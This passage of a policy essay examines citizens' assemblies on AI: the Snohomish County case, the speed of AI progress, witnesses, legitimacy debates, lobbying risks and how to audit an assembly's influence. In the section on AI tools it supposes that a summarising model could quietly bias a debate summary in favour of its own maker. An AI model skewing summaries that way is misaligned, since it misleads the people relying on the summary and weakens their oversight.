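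The assembly in Snohomish County, which is near Seattle and has over 870,000 residents, had the narrowest question of the three. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) reports that the council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use the assembly process. Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, organised the assembly and paid each member $500. It also delivered about 250 invitations by hand through social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address.

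The organisers selected 40 residents. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 worked on the final recommendations, so more than a quarter of those selected had no vote on the result. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* mistakenly gives 40 as the number who deliberated.

The members approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, each with at least 80% support. They agreed unanimously on only one, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. Another, supported by over 95%, would require an employee to check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident and to offer an appeal. A proposal that AI should not replace whole departments or types of job got 79%, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). If all 29 members voted, it fell one vote short.

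The narrow question annoyed some members. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, told KNKX that facilitators cut short discussion of the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own list of proposals, which the organisers agreed to add to the report as an appendix. A standing assembly could do better by putting such a subject forward for a later round.

The Herald expected the council to say which proposals it would implement, which it wouldn't, and why. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognised the assembly's work in July. Jared Mead, one of the two councillors behind the project, said that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it simply filed the proposals away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their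 county’s AI policies*). Five months later, there is no public sign of an adopted law or a point-by-point reply.

### Good discussion, little policy

Together, these cases are fair evidence that residents with very different views can deliberate on AI. In Snohomish, one group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others argued for a limit closer to 5%. A software engineer said he had come to think more about fairness, and a self-described Luddite who had hoped to "stop everything" came to see the value of AI translation. In French-speaking Switzerland, an assembly of 40 citizens agreed on 20 proposals in November 2025, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

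But most of this evidence comes from organisers, reporters and members who stayed to the end. A stronger test would measure what members know before and after the assembly, and compare them with similar residents who didn't take part. Snohomish's organisers planned an independent evaluation, which may help.

There is almost no evidence that any of the three changed policy. Snohomish still could, because the council that received its proposals has the power to adopt them. Neither of the two earlier panels had a sponsor that could turn its advice into law.

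### The problem of speed

METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, reported in November 2026 that the "time horizon" of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. At the reported rate, the horizon would grow to about 5.7 times its initial length between the first and last sessions of a nine-month assembly.

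| Process | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish, first session to final vote | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| Average assembly, first to last meeting | 3.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Nine-month assembly | 9 | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Snohomish, council vote to finished report | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Ostbelgien's care assembly, first session to final reply | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times |

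The Institute for Government, a British think tank, calculated from OECD data that assemblies meet for an average of nine days over 17 weeks. The table applies today's rate to every process, although some took place earlier and the rate may not last. METR also measures mostly software tasks. A horizon 5.7 times as long doesn't mean that software used for benefits makes 5.7 times fewer mistakes.

Most of the delay occurs outside the meetings. Snohomish's members finished in five weeks, but a year passed between the county council's vote and the report. A standing assembly already has members, staff and a budget, so it could skip much of the preparation. It could also save money, because convening a new assembly every time the technology changes would be expensive. The Institute for Government puts the average cost of an assembly at about £758,000.

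A standing assembly can take up a new subject. Brussels' permanent climate assembly, for example, is spending autumn 2026 on responsible digital technology, with about 65 residents, according to *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026).

Briefings go out of date too. In 2023, members of the UK panel discovered that ChatGPT had a knowledge cut-off and couldn't tell them the day's weather. Tennison and Davies thought that learning about such limits made AI seem less magical and left members more hopeful about it. Chatbots now routinely look up the weather, so that lesson is out of date. Before each vote, a standing assembly could hold a short session on what has changed since members heard the evidence.

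It could also schedule reviews of its older recommendations, though not all of them every year, because an assembly that made 35 recommendations a year would have 105 to review by its fourth year. It would be more practical to give each recommendation a condition that triggers its review. For example, members might reconsider the rule that officials must check every refusal if audits found that the checks almost never changed the outcome.

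Questions about consequences, such as who may lose a benefit and how they can appeal, are a good choice for a standing assembly because the answers should last longer than advice about a particular model. This matters because making an assembly permanent doesn't speed up legislation or let members predict what next year's models will do. A standing assembly is also of little use in an emergency unless its members have already set the limits.

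### Experts and industry witnesses

Members don't know at the start whom they need to hear from, so somebody else has to choose the first witnesses. In Brussels, a group of outside experts called the thematic observatory checks the quality of the content and the process. It includes two staff members of FARI, an AI institute run by two Brussels universities. A similar group could agree on a basic briefing for a national AI assembly, as long as the group included people who disagree about AI. Members should then be free to call their own witnesses.

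Officials should be among the witnesses. Snohomish members saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including one that assists 911 operators, but they couldn't question county staff about them. The county's executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, against the advice of one of the sponsoring councillors. Ostbelgien made the same mistake with its first assemblies. Officials could give evidence and leave before the members deliberate, which would protect independence just as well.

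Companies are a harder case, because they know things about their systems that nobody else knows and have a financial interest in the result. One of Snohomish's witnesses was Al Hleileh, chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company involved in public procurement. He was impressed that members asked what happens to their data when somebody buys the supplier, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision. His praise appears in Barrett and Greene's article, written in partnership with his company and with its support. Nothing suggests that he misled anyone, but members should know what a witness sells before they hear the evidence.

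An assembly on AI should hear from companies mainly about their own products, and ask for the important answers in writing. An auditor or critic should appear in the same session. If a supplier says its software refuses only 2% of eligible claimants, members need someone independent to check the figure, since their decision may depend on it.

### AI tools in the room

Organisers also increasingly use AI to run assemblies. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a DemocracyNext paper, judges a tool by whether it leaves members more capable than they were at the start. It calls tools that strengthen members' own abilities "complementary" and those that do the work for them "competitive".

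A complementary tool might turn a dense briefing into a podcast, translate a discussion live or prompt members to spell out their own values. A competitive tool might weigh the arguments for them, draft their contributions or guess their opinions from their age and background. The same tool can be either, depending on how it is used. A model's summary of the discussion replaces members' work if organisers present it to them as "what you said", but gives them a starting point if a facilitator checks it first and the members then rewrite it.

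The distinction is useful, but it is based more on argument than on measurement, and Chwalisz and colleagues say the effects still need to be measured. Some of their classifications also look generous. They count a tool that filters and prioritises members' questions for experts as complementary, but a question the tool ranks last may never reach the expert.

The company that makes an AI tool may also have a stake in what an assembly on AI decides. A model that summarises a debate on whether to restrict its own maker could bias the summary without anyone noticing. Translation and captions seem safe enough if people spot-check them. For summaries and draft recommendations, members should probably keep a human note-taker and compare that person's notes with the AI's version before they vote.

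## Judging legitimacy and influence

People outside a citizens' assembly may ask why its conclusions should count for more than their own, even if the lottery was fair and the discussion careful. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks advocates have no good answer if the assembly makes binding decisions.

### Why outsiders might refuse to defer

Advocates usually claim that an assembly's members mirror the population, and that evidence and discussion filter out their less considered opinions. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that neither claim justifies giving the members power, and that filtering their opinions makes them less representative of the population's.

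If members deserve power because they decide well, they don't need to resemble the population. A panel of experts might decide better, and so might a group that included foreigners or left out people with a stake in the result. If uninformed opinion deserves as little weight as this argument implies, it is also hard to see why everybody should vote in general elections.

The alternative argument, that members deserve power because they are like everyone else, is harder to make once deliberation has changed their views. Suppose 40 of 100 members arrive wanting to ban police use of facial recognition, and 70 want the ban after hearing the evidence. The other 30 heard the same evidence and disagreed, so a resident who has never studied the subject can't know which group she would have joined. The members also no longer mirror the public, since support outside the assembly is still about 40%.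 Lafont concludes that residents who disagree have no reason to trust a majority "neither like them nor accountable to them". A resident's MP may also be unlike her, but she can vote against the MP.

Lafont also doubts that bypassing the public can work for long. Most Europeans have made up their minds against the death penalty, so a politician would struggle to bring it back by exploiting a horrific crime. If only a hundred people had thought the question through, the rest of the public would be as easy to stir up as before.

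Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati have since written a book, *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), against proposals to replace elections with lotteries. Pénigaud de Mourgues reviews their case in *The Oasis and the Mirage*. Lafont and Urbinati say advocates confuse an equal chance of power with equal power. If a British assembly drew 66 new members a year from about 55 million adults, somebody eligible for 60 years would have roughly a one-in-14,000 chance of serving. In an election, everyone can take part at once, and voters choose between programmes as well as people.

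Lafont and Urbinati also object to the idea that a random sample embodies the people. Populist leaders make a similar claim, and those who accept it have little reason to justify decisions to anyone outside the assembly. Lafont and Urbinati also think advocates of assemblies treat politics too much as a search for solutions, when people often want incompatible things. For example, replacing benefits caseworkers with software may help taxpayers but harm staff and some claimants.

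Pénigaud de Mourgues finds parts of this criticism unfair. He argues that parliaments also claim both to reflect public opinion and to refine it, and few people think that incoherent. Advocates of lotteries generally reject rule by experts, and nobody demands obedience on the ground that they resemble the public. He adds that nobody has settled exactly how elected representatives should behave either.

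### Landemore's defence

Hélène Landemore's book *Open Democracy* sets out the main alternative. She would give lawmaking to a large body chosen by lot, but citizens outside it could launch initiatives, contribute through a permanent online platform and vote in referendums on central issues. In a symposium on the book, introduced by Jane Mansbridge, Landemore says the system needs referendums to be legitimate. She expects existing democracies to end up combining elections and lotteries.

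That concedes quite a lot to Lafont, who has moved some way toward Landemore's position. She and Urbinati would let citizens initiate and ratify some measures by popular vote, with a randomly chosen assembly selecting and amending what goes on the ballot. Lafont and Landemore mainly disagree about ordinary laws, which Landemore would let the assembly pass without a public vote.

Landemore also points out that elected chambers heavily over-represent rich, educated men. This is a good reply to the claim that parliaments mirror the public better, but not to the complaint that nobody can remove the assembly's members.

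Polling on the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, gives her a better reply. In *Politics Without Politicians*, an interview with Chwalisz, she says that a majority of the public supported 13 of the convention's 14 main proposals. The exception, a lower speed limit on motorways, was also the least popular inside the convention. If members' views stay this close to the public's after deliberation, the gap Lafont describes between the filter and the mirror is smaller than she fears.

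A poll is an easier test than a campaign, though. Christopher Achen, a political scientist at Princeton and a sceptic in the same symposium, notes that a British Columbian assembly's plan for electoral reform came close to winning its first referendum, which got little publicity. Voters heavily rejected reform in two later, better publicised referendums.

### When the assembly only advises

Most of Lafont's objection no longer applies if ministers make the decision and voters can remove them. She favours several advisory uses of assemblies. A minority can cite an assembly's conclusions to challenge the majority, and the public can cite them against a government that ignores a widely shared view. An assembly can also alert people to a new technology before they have formed an opinion about it. Her example is gene editing, but the same use applies equally to AI.

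Frazier's Constitution Council would still face the full objection, because its members would set a rule rather than give advice.

Even when an assembly only advises, a minister can cite the support of 70 residents as proof that "the people" support a policy, which makes opponents look undemocratic. And a report that only ministers read leaves the public no better informed. An assembly can reduce both problems by publishing its vote counts and the minority's reasons, and ministers should defend the policy as their own.

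Landemore, by contrast, thinks purely advisory assemblies are weak and prone to capture, and that they can give people an illusion of power. Requiring the government to reply to an assembly's recommendations is a sensible middle course, because it puts pressure on ministers but leaves the decision with them.

### Who turns up

Achen's main complaint is that the people who accept the invitation are disproportionately educated and upper-middle-class. About 80% of the people drawn for Iceland's assembly refused, and well over 90% did in Canada and the Netherlands. In British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, well-educated people held more than double their proportionate share of seats.

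Landemore replies that quotas, payment and childcare correct much of this. Pénigaud de Mourgues, who watched two French conventions, heard a "lower middle-class" accent instead. But quotas still miss the people who never reply, as in the lottery example. Achen also warns that angry citizens might join in large numbers during hard times. After widespread layoffs, an AI assembly might attract many people who blamed AI for losing their jobs. They would be entitled to take part, but organisers who hadn't asked about attitudes to AI would not notice the imbalance.

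A group that makes up 2% of the population can expect two seats in an assembly of 100, but a plain lottery would leave it with none about 13% of the time. A quota guarantees the two seats, but two people can't show how far the group disagrees. If its members divide evenly on a question, its two representatives will agree half the time, and the assembly may take the group to be unanimous. This matters for AI policy because AI errors can fall heavily on small groups, such as people with accents that speech recognition handles poorly. Holding separate sessions with more people from the group is probably better than asking two members to speak for it.

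### Who steers

*The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) describes how the organisers' choices shaped the convention. An environment ministry representative had 50 minutes to address all 150 members, while a think tank that favours shrinking the economy had five. Most of the experts came from state-sponsored agencies or think tanks. The members worked in five separate groups of 30, so most voted on measures they had not examined themselves.

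Pénigaud de Mourgues found members often unaware of the organisers' influence and very compliant towards them. He calls the facilitators the true "masterminds" of the discussions and says they work with few checks. Landemore, who sat on the governance committee of France's later assembly on the end of life, recalls a former member saying that members let the facilitators write the report because they had little practice in running things and didn't trust one another to do it.

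She is trying a remedy in Connecticut, where an assembly is considering property taxes. The 17 people on its governance committee were due to give up their votes on 11 July 2026, and assembly members would then choose the experts and the timetable. Members may choose badly, and whoever sets the original question still has much influence. But an AI assembly could make a similar handover after its first few sessions.

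An outsider can most easily check an assembly by asking who proposed each witness, how long each one spoke and who wrote the first draft of the recommendations. An assembly that can't produce these records deserves suspicion.

### A lasting target for lobbyists

A minister who wants a convenient answer can choose when to hold a one-off assembly and write its question, but has less freedom with a standing assembly whose calendar and agenda rules are already law.

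Longer terms give lobbyists more time to influence members. Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) considers a plan by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero for twenty legislative bodies chosen by lot, whose members would serve for three years. The reviewer expects bribes, insider trading tips and comfortable jobs for members and their relatives. Secret ballots would help, but lobbyists could still reward members for what they said in public debates.

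There is less to gain from influencing an advisory assembly than a legislature, and Pénigaud de Mourgues is right that nobody knows whether assembly members would be easier to corrupt than politicians. But a large AI company could offer a member a well-paid job without breaking any obvious rule. Members should have to disclose contacts with companies, and any job offers, during their term and for some time afterwards.

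The assembly's permanent office may be a more valuable target for lobbying than its members. Members leave after a year or two, while the secretary, the facilitators and the expert group may stay for a decade. A company that helps to write the standard briefing on AI could influence every new intake without meeting a member. If the expert group never rotates, making the assembly permanent could make it less independent.

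Long terms would also widen the gap between members and the public that worries Lafont. Pénigaud de Mourgues saw members start out humble but later claim authority based on their competence. By the end, the climate convention's members distrusted the public even more than they distrusted the government.

### Organised publics

Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, political scientists at Johns Hopkins University, think that work on AI and democracy relies too much on deliberation among randomly chosen people. They argue that citizens form their views and gain power through lasting groups such as parties, unions, churches and social movements. Members of these groups learn to bargain because they have interests at stake and expect to meet again, whereas members of a temporary assembly are strangers who deliberate together and then go home.

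One example is an American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, but patients and donor families forced their way in. The groups disagreed about what was fair and took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept.

Another example is ISAIAH, a coalition of churches, Islamic centres, child-care providers and others in Minnesota. It helped win a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-vote majority in the state senate. The Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling had divided the coalition, but its leaders, who had spent years negotiating with one another, held it together.

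A standing assembly answers only part of this criticism. Farrell and Han accept that longer-lived assemblies would plausibly do better, because they could create lasting shared interests. But although the institution lasts, its members rotate out, and it has no wider membership. ISAIAH can mobilise congregations and child-care centres across the state if a minister ignores it, while a hundred former assembly members can do little more than write letters.

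Still, organised groups also leave some people out. A claimant who loses a benefit may never learn that software was involved, so she is unlikely to join a campaign about it. AI companies, by contrast, are already very well organised. A lottery can reach people no group represents, and unions or patients' groups can press for answers after the assembly's members have left. An AI assembly would benefit from letting such groups propose questions and respond publicly to its reports.

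National assemblies can become well known. In a June 2020 poll, seven in ten French people had heard of the climate convention's proposals, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). But that convention followed the yellow vest protests and had the president's personal backing. People who had heard of the proposals also may not have known the arguments for them. A standing assembly could commission a yearly survey in which residents name one of its recommendations and give a reason for or against it.

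### What happened to the French proposals

The climate convention's task was to find ways to cut French emissions by 40% by 2030. Despite his "without filter" promise, Macron rejected three of its 149 proposals, including a tax on dividends, the news site Natura Sciences reports. The convention's official mission statement committed the government only to a public response, and under the French constitution only parliament can pass a law, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers. Macron later said that the members' text was not "the Bible or the Koran".

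Researchers and campaigners disagree widely about how many proposals the government adopted. By Courant's count, it accepted 10% unchanged, modified 37% and rejected 53%. European Alternatives, a civil society group, counted 15 proposals, or about a tenth, as effectively carried out. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of the proposals, and another 51% in modified form.

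The difference is partly because Courant was writing in June 2021, when the main climate bill was still before parliament, while the later study could include four more years of policy. The rest depends largely on what counts as a modified proposal. Members wanted to make ecocide, or severe damage to the environment, a crime. The government created a lesser offence instead, and members gave the government 2.7 out of 10 for that measure. Analysts could reasonably record this as either a modified success or a refusal.

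The government's own count was even more generous. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists twelve measures that the government considered partly or fully implemented, although they were missing from the 2021 budget bill, where the group thought they belonged. One was to encourage compostable packaging made from plants. The government pointed to €80 million to help local authorities handle organic waste, which is related but isn't what the members asked for. Réseau Action Climat campaigns on climate policy, so it had an incentive to count strictly.

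Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. An AI assembly could similarly expect ministers to readily accept a training fund for workers but resist a ban on automated refusals. However, the researchers credit the convention with putting some proposals on the agenda that had not been part of the established debate, so the government wasn't simply choosing what it already wanted.

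### An influence audit

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of influence because governments often accept what they were going to do anyway. In a hypothetical example, an assembly on AI policy makes 40 recommendations and the government accepts 24, but 15 of those were already in its plans. Departments carry out six of the other nine.

| | Number | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations made | 40 | 100% |
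| Accepted | 24 | 60% |
| Accepted and not already planned | 9 | 22.5% |
| Accepted, not already planned and carried out | 6 | 15% |

The government can truthfully report that it accepted 60% of the recommendations. But at most 15% show attributable influence, meaning a policy change that would probably not have happened without the assembly. This figure is an upper limit because a court case or a scandal could have produced some of the six changes counted.

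Landemore cites an OECD finding that public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81% of the 55 cases with data. That figure is comparable to the 60% in the example, and it doesn't measure how many of the changes the assemblies caused.

Deciding which policies were "already planned" is the hardest part of judging influence. Achen argues that Irish politicians used an assembly on abortion as political cover, since polls showed that most voters already wanted a more liberal law. Landemore replies that the same politicians had not dared to act without one. If she is right, the assembly had great influence even though the idea predated it. An auditor should therefore count a policy as already planned only if it had a budget or a start date before the assembly met.

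A standing assembly's office could publish a list of such plans before each round and check it two years later. The office should also describe the changes, because one new right of appeal may matter more than five information campaigns. If members care about their score, they may recommend whatever ministers already like.

### Signs of failure

Late or empty replies are the easiest sign to spot. According to the Institute for Government, the Irish government sets a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and gives reasons for those it rejects. A reply that only lists existing policies does neither. In France, a deputy put a citizen's question about the "without filter" promise to the environment minister in May 2021 (Forteza, 2021, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*). The question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended 13 months later.

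The agenda may also start to avoid controversial subjects. If parliament spends a year arguing about police surveillance and job losses while the assembly discusses digital skills, somebody is probably steering the assembly away from conflict. It would be just as worrying if nearly every vote were unanimous. Pénigaud de Mourgues noticed that members grow fond of one another and avoid procedures that might divide them, including majority votes. An assembly may therefore need to invite minority reports.

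The members' own assessment is also worth publishing. Members of the French convention gave the government an overall mark of 3 out of 10 at their last session, in February 2021. Members also express a judgment when they stop attending before the final vote.

Falling acceptance of invitations is harder to see because quotas can hide it. In the lottery example at the start, 2.5% of the non-graduates who received a letter volunteered, giving 480 volunteers for 65 seats. If the rate fell to 0.5%, only about 97 would volunteer, but that would still be enough to fill every seat, and the published profile of the members would look just as balanced. The office should therefore report acceptance rates for each group in every round, and compare them with response rates for official surveys to check whether people have stopped answering government letters in general.
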